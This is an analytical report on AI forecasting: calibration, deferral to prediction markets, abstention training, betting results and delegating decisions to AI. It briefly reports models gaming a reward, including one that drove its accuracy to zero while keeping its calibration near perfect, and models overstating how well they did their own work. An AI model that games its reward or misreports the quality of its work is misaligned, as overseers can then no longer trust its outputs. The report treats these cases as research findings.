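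Claude's results are more credible, since it answered "no" 191 times and gave less than 50% on 177 questions. It was still overconfident. It gave 36 events less than a 10% chance, and its stated probabilities implied that about two of them would happen, but seven did. It gave another 20 events more than a 90% chance, which implied that about one would fail to happen, but six failed to. These samples are small, and the models had little information besides the question.

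KalshiBench provides no evidence on whether models can tell when they outperform another forecaster, because Nel compares them with the overall frequency of "yes" and not with Kalshi's prices. Better calibration might not help models judge this anyway, since a developer can supply much of it by adjusting their forecasts afterward. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus synthesis, reports that recalibrating the forecasts of tournament bots improved their Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016. That is more than six times the gain that Tiwari and colleagues found from adding models to a reference.

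A model's behavior might be a better guide to when it has the advantage than its stated confidence. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of +0.109 against the market when it made four to seven searches, +0.007 with eight to twelve and −0.115 with thirteen or more. The model may search longer when it has found nothing decisive. But the score was −0.811 with one to three searches, based on only 48 forecasts, and the number of searches also depends on how hard the question is. A deferral rule could use the search count as one signal among several.

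### Predicting success on other tasks

Outside forecasting, researchers have tested more directly whether models can judge their own limits. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

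Barkan and colleagues then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them, and the model could see its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious overall, and they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. A forecasting model that improved in the same way would defer to the reference forecaster more often but would be only slightly better at telling when it should.

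The models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they gave, but those estimates were too high, which led to poor decisions. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that correcting the estimates from outside could be enough to improve the decisions.

Newer work also finds overconfidence, with large differences between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that models can be overconfident even after finishing a task. A Gemini model rating its completed work predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%.

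*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) let models solve a problem themselves or delegate it, a choice that resembles deferral. Every model kept more problems than it could solve. The paper also points out that a model could keep the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. Similarly, a forecaster that defers on 80% of questions because it has learned that markets are usually better could still defer on the wrong questions.

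*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have information about their own reliability that other models lack. It trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of them would get right, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. A small model trained on the past successes and failures of eight models predicted correctness better than separate predictors trained on each model alone. It transferred well to new models and less well to new datasets, but recalibrating it on 5% of a new dataset largely fixed its calibration there.

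*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) also found that past results were a better guide than stated confidence, this time in coding and agent tasks with stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The advantage was not always large. The fifth of cases with the lowest confidence contained 50% of all errors when the estimate came from past experience, compared with 45% when the model stated its confidence. Stated confidence is still useful in these models, so Tiwari and colleagues' results for four older models may be too pessimistic about current ones. However, a model can partly check its answers in these tasks, which a forecaster can't do before the outcome is known.

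### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer and gives nothing for a wrong one, so guessing always pays. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a 7-billion-parameter model give an answer and a confidence c, and changed the reward to

[1 if the answer is right, else 0] − (c − [1 if the answer is right, else 0])².

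Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the best confidence to state for an answer with probability p of being right is c = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The combination doesn't work with every proper score. If the log score replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores zero, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

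On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. On other datasets the error was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from conventional training but still large. A separate classifier that judged the conventionally trained model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, so the model that judges the answers doesn't have to be the one that gives them.

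Rewarding a model only for good self-assessment can make its answers worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small model trained with only the Brier term as its reward. Its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was nearly perfect, because it gave wrong answers and correctly expressed no confidence in them.

A forecaster can't exploit this loophole when its reward is the Brier score of its event forecast, since it doesn't choose whether the event happens. But it could if a developer rewarded it for correctly predicting whether it will beat a reference forecaster. Against a market at 97%, a model could change its forecast to 98% and correctly predict that it will probably win, or to 0% and correctly predict that it will probably lose. Either would be easier than improving the forecast, so the reward would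 also have to include the forecast's own score.

Several groups have trained models on event forecasts with this kind of reward. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated. But in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), no trained model had a lower Brier score than Polymarket on its own. Better-calibrated forecasts also don't show where the reference is weak.

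The survey also describes training on market prices, which are available long before the outcomes. This gives faster feedback, but a model that learns to match the price can't learn to tell when the price is wrong. In a related experiment, Metaculus tested an automatically optimized prompt, chosen because it brought GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the Metaculus crowd's. It did worse than the original prompt in a live tournament, earning 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71.

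### Training to abstain

Other methods train a model to withhold answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two of them. R-Tuning trains the model to add "I am sure" to questions it originally got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward r for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should abstain when p is below (1 + r)/2, which is 50% when r is zero.

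*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead varies the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of λ and a score of zero for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The method uses Chow's rule as a training reward and trains the model to follow a different policy for each level of risk.

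*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. It is less clear whether this caution carries over to new material. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares such training with a calibrated confidence filter on two sets of factual questions, and distinguishes better selection of answers from evidence that a model abstains reliably across datasets.

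All of these abstention results come from question answering, and none of the rewards depends on how good the alternative source is, so they train absolute rather than relative confidence. To train deferral, a developer would have to give the model the reference's score, −(g − y)², when it defers and −(f − y)² when it answers. This could be tried on resolved questions with recorded prices, provided the training data didn't leak the outcomes.

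### No direct test of current models with search

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether current frontier models with web search can judge when their forecasts are better than a reference forecaster's. Tiwari and colleagues used small open models without search. Lee and colleagues gave stronger models search but withheld the market price and didn't ask the models to rate themselves against it.

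The nearest substitute is to show a system the market price and check whether its final forecast improves on it. A system that could tell when it had no advantage would at least do no worse than the price. ForecastBench's standard models failed this test in Dominus's analysis, scoring worse than if they had copied the price. Gemini 3.8 Flash also failed in the test by Tao and colleagues, even with saved search results to read. The AIA Forecaster passed in a backtest of 76 questions, but leaks were possible. Superforecasters, who also saw the prices, did better than the market, and at least one of them explicitly deferred to it, writing that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

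None of these results tests whether a model can recognize an advantage separately from whether it exaggerates that advantage. A model might depart from the price on the right questions and in the right direction but move too far, and its score would then look no better than if it had misjudged where it had an advantage.

In a direct test, researchers would collect one forecast before the model sees the market price and another after it sees the price, the name of the market, its trading volume and the model's own record on similar questions. They would then check whether the first forecast beat the price, on average, on the questions where the second implied that it would. They should also apply a simple statistical rule to the same record, because if the rule selects questions equally well, the model's self-knowledge adds nothing.

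If the model's true edge on the questions it selects is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the score difference is 0.10, the test needs about 780 selected questions. A model that reports an advantage on one question in five would have to be given about 3,900 questions in total. ForecastBench poses that many market questions in about seven months.

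## What disagreement with a strong forecaster shows, and what betting adds

A model whose forecast is far from the market price has to decide how much to move toward that price, even when it has no record on similar questions. A simple argument for moving most of the way is that the price pools what many people know, so when the two disagree, the model is more likely to be wrong than the market. A post on Econlib makes the stronger claim that no individual AI will be smarter than a market that includes many smart people and many other AIs.

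### Replies to the argument for yielding

A market price reflects little information when few people trade. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) reports that Polymarket's market on US inflation in January 2026 had a total trading volume of $69,472, divided among contracts for different ranges of the inflation rate. An economist who follows rents closely could plausibly know more than the traders who set those prices. But thinly traded markets aren't necessarily easy for a language model to beat. *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026) found that Polymarket was more accurate than the models at every level of liquidity.

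Trading costs also leave some errors in place, because nobody profits from correcting a two-cent error if trading costs three cents. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the best buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. This can explain why a price is off by a few points, but it explains little of a fifteen-point difference between the price and a model's forecast.

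Market prices can be slow to reflect news, but models are often slower. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models beat Kalshi's prices well before an event but fell behind as it approached and traders reacted to breaking news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that AI agents trading stocks picked the right kind of news but acted on it too late to profit.

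A model's best reason not to defer to the market price is that it has information the traders lack. It may have read a long document that none of them opened, or have a better idea of how rarely such events happen. But traders can also use language models, and when they do, the price already includes much of what another model would add. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), any edge over a busy, well-calibrated market is likely to be only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. The superforecasters' estimated edge on ForecastBench, 0.017, is within that range.

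### The no-trade theorem

Economists have a stricter version of the argument, the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. Suppose traders start with the same beliefs, dislike risk and have already made every exchange that benefits both sides. Some of them then receive private information. Under the theorem, this information alone cannot lead to a trade from which both sides expect to gain, if it is common knowledge that both want to trade.

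Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and its owner offers 50 cents for a contract on it. The seller should wonder what the buyer knows and raise their own estimate. If the seller still wants to sell, the buyer should conclude that the seller has evidence against the event, and lower their estimate. The bet only moves money between them, so they cannot both expect to profit once each has fully accounted for the other's willingness to trade.

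People do trade, so real markets must break some of these conditions. A bank may buy contracts as insurance against a change in interest rates, and a fan may bet on their own team. Traders can also start from different beliefs, or ignore what the other side's offer implies. Before betting on a disagreement, the model's owner should ask why anyone is selling at that price. In a market on a football match, fan loyalty is a plausible reason, and the bet may then be worth making. If the seller most likely has more recent news, the model should defer to the market price.

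### Disagreeing with peers and superiors

Philosophers have studied the same problem without betting. Adam Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that we should give the conclusions of someone we consider equally reliable as much weight as our own. Otherwise, we could conclude that we are the better judge just by noting our disagreements and assuming that the other person was wrong in most of them. A model would make the same mistake if it used its own forecasts to decide how often the market is wrong.

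In David Christensen's example, also from 2007, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are usually equally good at this, both should become less confident. But if one had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other could dismiss that answer, because comparing it with the total doesn't depend on whose arithmetic they trust. Similarly, a forecaster could dismiss a market price that hasn't moved since an official announcement settled the question.

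Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that what we should believe depends on what the evidence supports, so the friend who calculated correctly has more reason to keep their answer. This may be right as a theory of rationality, but it is hard to apply, because the friend who made the mistake also thinks they calculated correctly.

A market with a better record than the model is a superior, not a peer. Elga recommends that when we trust an adviser's judgment but the adviser may lack some of our evidence, we believe what we expect the adviser would believe with that evidence. For a market, this means estimating what the price would be if traders had read what the model has read. If a central banker gave a surprising speech two minutes ago and the price hasn't moved, the model may be right to depart from it. If the speech was a week ago, traders have almost certainly taken it into account.

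### How much of a gap is the model's error

In the previous section's example, a model is typically off by ten percentage points and a market by five. If these are the standard deviations of independent errors, and we have no other information about the event, we should expect four fifths of any gap between the two forecasts to come from the model's error and one fifth from the market's, whatever the size of the gap. The last column of the table also assumes that the errors follow bell curves.

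| Gap between model and market | Expected truth's distance from the market | Expected truth's distance from the model | Chance that the model is closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 point | 4 points | 37% |
| 15 points | 3 points | 12 points | 16% |
| 30 points | 6 points | 24 points | 2% |

A larger gap is therefore a stronger reason not to replace the market's forecast with the model's. If the two were equally accurate, the justified share would be one half, which matches Elga's equal weight for peers. With these standard deviations, the share would be lower if the errors were correlated, perhaps because the model reads the same news as the traders, and it would be zero at a correlation of 0.5.

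The calculation changes if markets sometimes fail badly. Suppose one market in ten has a typical error of 30 points, while the model's typical error is always ten. If the model and the market then differ by 30 points, there is a 48% chance that the market is one of the bad ones, and the justified share rises to 53%. This assumes that only markets fail. If one in ten of the model's forecasts is just as bad, the share falls to 37%.

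So a large gap may be a sign of error, but it doesn't show by itself that the market is wrong. We also need evidence that the market is unusually weak on this question, such as low trading volume or an old price. The type of question can matter a great deal. In TimeSeek, when Claude Opus 4.5 strongly disagreed with the market, it was usually closer to the outcome than the market was if the price was near 50%, but rarely if the price was near certainty.

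### The *Financial Times* test

Markets on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions are hard to beat because many professionals trade in them. In the July 2026 *Financial Times* test described earlier, an AI system only matched the market on these decisions. The newspaper concluded, as quoted by Good Judgment, that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

The AI had largely deferred to the market. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two market-based sources, CME FedWatch and Polymarket, as its starting points. This was a sensible default, but it means the test doesn't show whether the AI could have found the market's errors on its own. The sample was also small, since the Fed held only 14 scheduled meetings between November 2024 and the end of June 2026.

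The superforecasters' results suggest that people can beat even this market. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis, summarized in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024–2025. According to Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, the newspaper also found them ahead in 2023. The company's own comparison, *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, covers 25 central bank decisions and also favors the superforecasters. Good Judgment, unlike the *Financial Times*, has a commercial interest in these results.

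However, according to a working paper covered by Fortune (2026), Kalshi has a perfect record on Fed decisions. Both findings can be true, because if the market's favorite wins every time, a forecaster who gives the favorite a higher probability than the market does always gets a better score. In the earlier example, with the market at 92% and the superforecasters at 100%, one surprise would cancel the superforecasters' gains from 24 meetings, or three years. Scores from a period with few surprises are therefore not a reliable way to tell good judgment from overconfidence.

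Good Judgment's best example is therefore one in which the market moved the wrong way. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. They had a specific reason to think that traders were overreacting, because the Fed had given no sign of a change. However, this is only one case, and Good Judgment selected it.

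### Profiting from a worse forecast

A profitable bet against the market doesn't show that a model forecasts better than the market. Suppose the market gives 50%, the model gives 70%, and the expected truth is 54%, as the four-fifths rule implies. Buying a contract for 50 cents earns an expected 4 cents before costs, even though the model's forecast is 16 points from the expected truth and the market's is only 4 points away.

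The bet makes money because the model is on the right side of the price. Before costs, this requires only that some of the model's disagreement with the market is justified, but the model forecasts better than the market only if more than half of it is. A real profit is therefore evidence that the model would add information to the market's forecast, but not that the model's forecast should replace the market's.

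Trading costs mean the model needs a larger disagreement with the market to profit from a bet. If the best buying and selling prices are five cents apart, centered on 50 cents, the buyer pays 52.5 cents and the expected profit falls to 1.5 cents. When only a fifth of the disagreement is justified, the model must differ from the market by more than 12.5 points to expect a profit after paying the extra 2.5 cents. On smaller disagreements, it should not bet.

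Lightning Rod Labs, which trains forecasting models, reports that its Foresight-32B model forecast 251 live Polymarket questions in July 2025 without seeing the prices. The model's Brier score was 0.199, much worse than the market's 0.170, but the company says the model would have made a profit by betting one share whenever it disagreed with the price by more than its own calibration error. That error was 6 points on the same 251 questions, so if the betting rule used that figure, it relied on outcomes that nobody knew when the model made its forecasts.

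*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* also reports profits for all four models in its trading simulation, though none had a better Brier score than Polymarket. One of the best models made $52 on bets costing $433, a return of 12% rather than the roughly 20% given in the paper's text. The simulation used the last quoted price, which might not have been available to a real trader.

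A forecaster can also match the market's accuracy and still lose money betting. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 on 1,367 Kalshi events, compared with 0.187 for the market, a difference well within the margin of error. But betting $1 on every contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents on average. One likely reason is that a small error on an unlikely event can lose much of a bet while barely changing the Brier score. If a contract has a 1% chance of paying $1 and costs 2 cents, a buyer loses half the stake on average, but a forecast that is off by one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. The betting rule also didn't allow GPT-5 to skip a contract.

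### Stake size as graded abstention

A bettor can also abstain partially, by betting less. The best-known rule for this is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. For a contract that costs g and that the bettor believes has a probability p of paying $1, the rule is to stake

(p − g) ÷ (1 − g)

of the available money. This maximizes long-run growth if p is correct. The stake is zero when p equals g and increases steadily with the disagreement.

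If a model trusts its own 70% forecast when the price is 50 cents, it stakes 40% of its money under the rule. If the true chance is 54%, each such bet has a positive expected profit, but betting this way repeatedly usually loses much of the money. One win and one loss, in either order, turn $100 into $84, because $100 × 1.4 × 0.6 = $84. After 20 bets, a typical bettor would have about a third of the money left.

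| Stake, as a share of available money | Basis | Typical growth per bet if the true chance is 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Full Kelly stake for 70% | −5.2% |
| 10% | A quarter of that stake | +0.30% |
| 8% | Full Kelly stake for 54% | +0.32% |

Moving the forecast only a fifth of the way from the market's probability to the model's cuts the Kelly stake to a fifth. Betting a fixed fraction of the full Kelly stake is therefore equivalent to moving the forecast only that fraction of the way toward the model. Raven-Agent, the trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), bets a quarter of the full Kelly stake because its probabilities are only estimates.

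Wang and colleagues also replayed past Polymarket trades with different staking rules. Betting $10 on each of 58 trades lost 10.7%. Betting the same total in proportion to the size of each disagreement lost 55.5%, as we would expect if the largest disagreements were mostly the model's errors. The complete system removed 16 of the trades and used quarter-Kelly stakes with risk limits. It gained 15.9%, whereas equal stakes on the same 42 trades lost 4.7%. A few large winning bets could explain that difference, and some of the trades had not yet resolved.

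### Trading tests of 2025 and 2026

Larger tests have had mostly discouraging results. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) recorded the offers on Polymarket over one week in February 2026 and simulated what seven models would have paid. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed Kalshi trading, including fees, to test a small model and a simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average.

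| Test | Money and costs | Size | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Kalshi | Simulated, at quoted prices | 1,367 events | −5.7% for GPT-5, the best model |
| Cheng and colleagues, Polymarket | Simulated, against recorded offers | 36,165 predictions by 7 models | +17.6% and +6.2% for two models; −9.2% to −25.2% for five |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kalshi | Real | 2,916 trades by 6 models over 57 days | −16.0% to −30.8% |
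| Zhang and colleagues, Polymarket | Real | 481 trades by 5 models over four weeks | −0.1% to −2.7% |
| Arora and Malpani, Kalshi | Simulated, with fees | 4 episodes | −2.77% for GPT-4.1-nano; +1.67% for the simple rule |

The two profits in PolyBench are weak evidence of skill. For the best model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the average return per trade was 0.02 of its standard deviation. Even if the model had made about 5,100 independent trades, that average would be only 1.4 standard errors above zero. Much of its profit came from a few unlikely events that paid more than ten times the stake. Cheng and colleagues convert its return into an annual rate of 4,067%, which assumes that someone could keep finding such bets all year. Their results suggest otherwise, because returns shrank as stakes rose toward $1,000 and used up the best offers.

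All seven models did better when they staked more on forecasts they were more confident in. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the models have some awareness of when they are right. But a model will often be most confident about events that the market also considers likely, and contracts on those events rarely lose everything. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could tell when their forecasts were better than the market's.

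The real-money test shows how misleading a short record can be. xAI's Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6 and ended the test on March 9 down 20.0%. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in TimeSeek, lost 25.9%. Losses were smaller on Polymarket, which may be because models do better when they can choose their own markets. Or the models may have risked less of their money there, which would make the losses look smaller because returns are measured against the whole account.

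Training a model to be right more often doesn't necessarily make it more profitable, because accuracy counts every correct prediction equally, while profit also depends on the price paid. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training improved an agent's accuracy but worsened its returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

### Profits that companies report

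Some startups report much better results. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with investments designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. These are the companies' own claims, and people whose systems lost money have little reason to talk about them at a conference.

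This kind of selection could easily explain the stock-market claim. If luck alone moves a fund's return by about 15 points in either direction, about one unskilled fund in twenty will finish at least 25 points ahead. Selection is a less likely explanation for the Kalshi claim. At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, and there are far fewer than 57,000 AI forecasting startups. If the account is accurate and nobody added money along the way, the system probably had an edge. That edge could have come from speed, or from checking hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes, even if the system's forecasts were no better than the price in a busy market.

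Records that include every participant are less impressive. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 AI agents that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days, and a later group. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the later one lost money. In stocks, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found no run with a significant return beyond that explained by its market exposure, and a simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent.

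Even a real edge may not last. The founder with the $2 million told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat the result, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

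## Deciding when to hand decisions to an AI forecaster

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a company will lose $100,000 if the Fed cuts rates, unless it pays $65,000 for full protection. Without protection, its average loss is $100,000 times the chance of a cut, so protection is worth buying only when that chance is above 65%. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the same rule to weather warnings, where precautions are worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds their cost divided by the loss they would prevent.

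The company buys the $65,000 protection if it uses the market's 70% forecast, but not if it uses the model's 55%. If the true chance is 60%, going without protection costs $60,000 on average, so using the model's forecast saves an average of $5,000. The result can be different if protection has another price, even with the same forecasts and true chance.

| Price of protection | Decision at the market's 70% | Decision at the model's 55% | Average cost using the market | Average cost using the model |
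|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | Buy | Buy | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $58,000 | Buy | Don't buy | $58,000 | $60,000 |
| $65,000 | Buy | Don't buy | $65,000 | $60,000 |
| $80,000 | Don't buy | Don't buy | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If both forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold, as they do at every price below $55,000 or above $70,000, the company makes the same decision with either. At $58,000, the market's forecast leads to the better decision, although the model's forecast has the better expected Brier score.

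The Brier score can still be translated into money. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) shows that half of the expected score equals the average loss over all possible thresholds, each counted equally. In the example, the model's advantage of 0.0075 corresponds to an average saving of $375 across all prices from zero to $100,000. This average is a fair summary for a forecaster whose users face many different prices, but a company that always faces the same price would do better to add up what following each forecaster would have cost it. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues more generally that a standard score may give too little weight to the probabilities that matter for a particular decision. The best way to combine forecasts can also depend on the price. In a simulation in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), four formulas did equally well when protection cost half of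 the loss. When it cost a fifth, simple averaging led to an avoidable expense of 0.182, compared with a minimum of 0.165.

### Waiting until the AI has proved itself

A natural rule is to delegate a decision only where the AI demonstrably outperforms the reference forecaster. This guards against relying on systems that are well marketed but have no track record. But it assumes that a reference exists, that outcomes arrive soon enough to learn from, that past cases resemble the current one, and that errors in either direction do equal harm.

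Many important questions have no reference forecast. A government deciding whether to require a vaccine wants to know how many people would die with and without the requirement. Prediction markets rarely cover these conditional questions, partly because, as Alexander notes, the organizer has to refund every bet if the condition doesn't come true. AI systems will answer them, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

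Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, so a forecast that assumes a Democratic win will correctly predict a worse economy, even though the Democrats did not cause it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to a separate tool for choices they control, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well such causal forecasts work. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure this with Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Nobody knows yet how far the results will apply outside the game.

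A strict reading of the rule forbids using AI for any of these questions, which leaves the person with a guess that has no track record either. It makes more sense to compare the AI with whatever the person would otherwise use, such as a historical frequency.

Long-range questions often allow an AI's forecast to be compared with a reference forecaster's, but the outcome comes too late to show which was more accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on the wording. These models will be long obsolete when the answer is known in fourteen years. A partial remedy is to find nearer questions that bear on the distant one. In a small study with eight superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute used structured interviews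 to find questions resolving by 2030 that would help predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, these were nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. However, "informative" here refers to how much the superforecasters expected the answers to change their minds, and no outcome has yet tested those expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists track records for long-range questions as an open problem.

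The assumption that the past resembles the present fails most clearly for AI progress itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year, but AI solved one in September. A good record in one subject also may not carry over to another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have done much worse at predicting its politics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will develop.

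Warren Hatch of Good Judgment sees a lasting role for people in such conditions because "machines are backward looking by definition". *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes similar findings from research on product demand, where AI does best when data arrive often but people are still needed for unexpected events. But human forecasters also missed the mathematics result. When the past is a poor guide, the reference forecaster may be as unreliable as the AI, so deferring to it is not necessarily safer.

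Acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed cost the same only when the threshold is 50%. For the company in the example, buying unnecessary protection wastes $65,000, while failing to buy it when the Fed does cut costs an extra $35,000. The difference is far larger for rare disasters. Suppose a town can spend $1 million on a temporary barrier that would prevent $100 million of flood damage. The reference forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 0.5%, the model puts it at 2%, and the model is right. Not building the barrier costs $2 million on average, twice as much as building it. Yet the model's lead on the Brier score is only 0.000225, and confirming that lead would take about 2,700 independent questions.

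The town shouldn't wait for that evidence. If it finds the two forecasts equally credible, it should put the chance at 1.25% and build the barrier. If the forecasts were swapped, with the model at 0.5%, it should still build. A model therefore needs less of a track record when its forecast favors cheap protection than when it favors going without. Costs can also depend on earlier decisions. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for losses that build on one another and for people who stop trusting warnings after repeated false alarms. It finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on assumptions about compounding.

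### Using a model of unknown quality

Some people need a guarantee that using an AI won't make their forecasts worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) works out when someone who doesn't know how good the AI is can have that guarantee. If the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth, and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, then giving its forecasts a small weight is certain to reduce expected squared error. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee is possible only when the AI is informative enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to make up for it.

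Byun and Wilder tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on ForecastBench, where their cautious mixture was no better than the recalibrated human forecast. They report a correlation of 0.963 between human and AI errors. Both errors include the unpredictability of the event, so the high correlation doesn't show that people and AI make the same mistakes. On questions with a true chance of 50%, two forecasters who are each typically off by ten percentage points, independently of each other, would have an error correlation of 0.96. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what a constant forecast of 50% would get on yes/no questions, so the data may have a problem.

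If one bad decision could bankrupt a company, it can reasonably demand a guarantee before relying on the model. For small, repeated decisions, a positive expected gain is enough, and the company can limit how much it stakes on the model until the model has a track record. It should also be willing to combine the model's forecasts with the reference's, since even a less accurate model may make the reference's forecasts more accurate.

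### Who decides when to defer

The model itself could decide, but the evidence in the section on self-assessment gives little reason to rely on it alone. The model would also need to know the user's costs. Whether the company should care about the gap between 55% and 70% depends on the price of protection, which is not part of the forecasting question. There is still a reason to let the AI hand cases to people. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that this makes it easier for people to work with systems that outperform them, partly because people and AI differ in how well they judge their own knowledge.

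A rule fitted to past results is easier to inspect, but it is limited to the signals it is given. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of 952 test items. Using calibrated confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the human majority's raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more items. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

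Fitting a rule also requires people to check some of the AI's work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns during the work which tasks would benefit most from a limited number of human checks. This suits an organization with many similar tasks, but it can't help with a question unlike any earlier one.

A human supervisor can notice that circumstances have changed, and sometimes responds well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents that could answer on their own. Teams lost points for wrong answers and could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, and those teams captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight, although 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have. These conditions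 were unusually favorable because players learned within moments whether an agent was right, while someone supervising event forecasts may wait months to find out.

Without quick feedback, a supervisor has to rely on beliefs about the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were much more likely to delegate to an AI if they believed more strongly in its accuracy or had more trust in automation generally. How much they knew about AI made no reliable difference.

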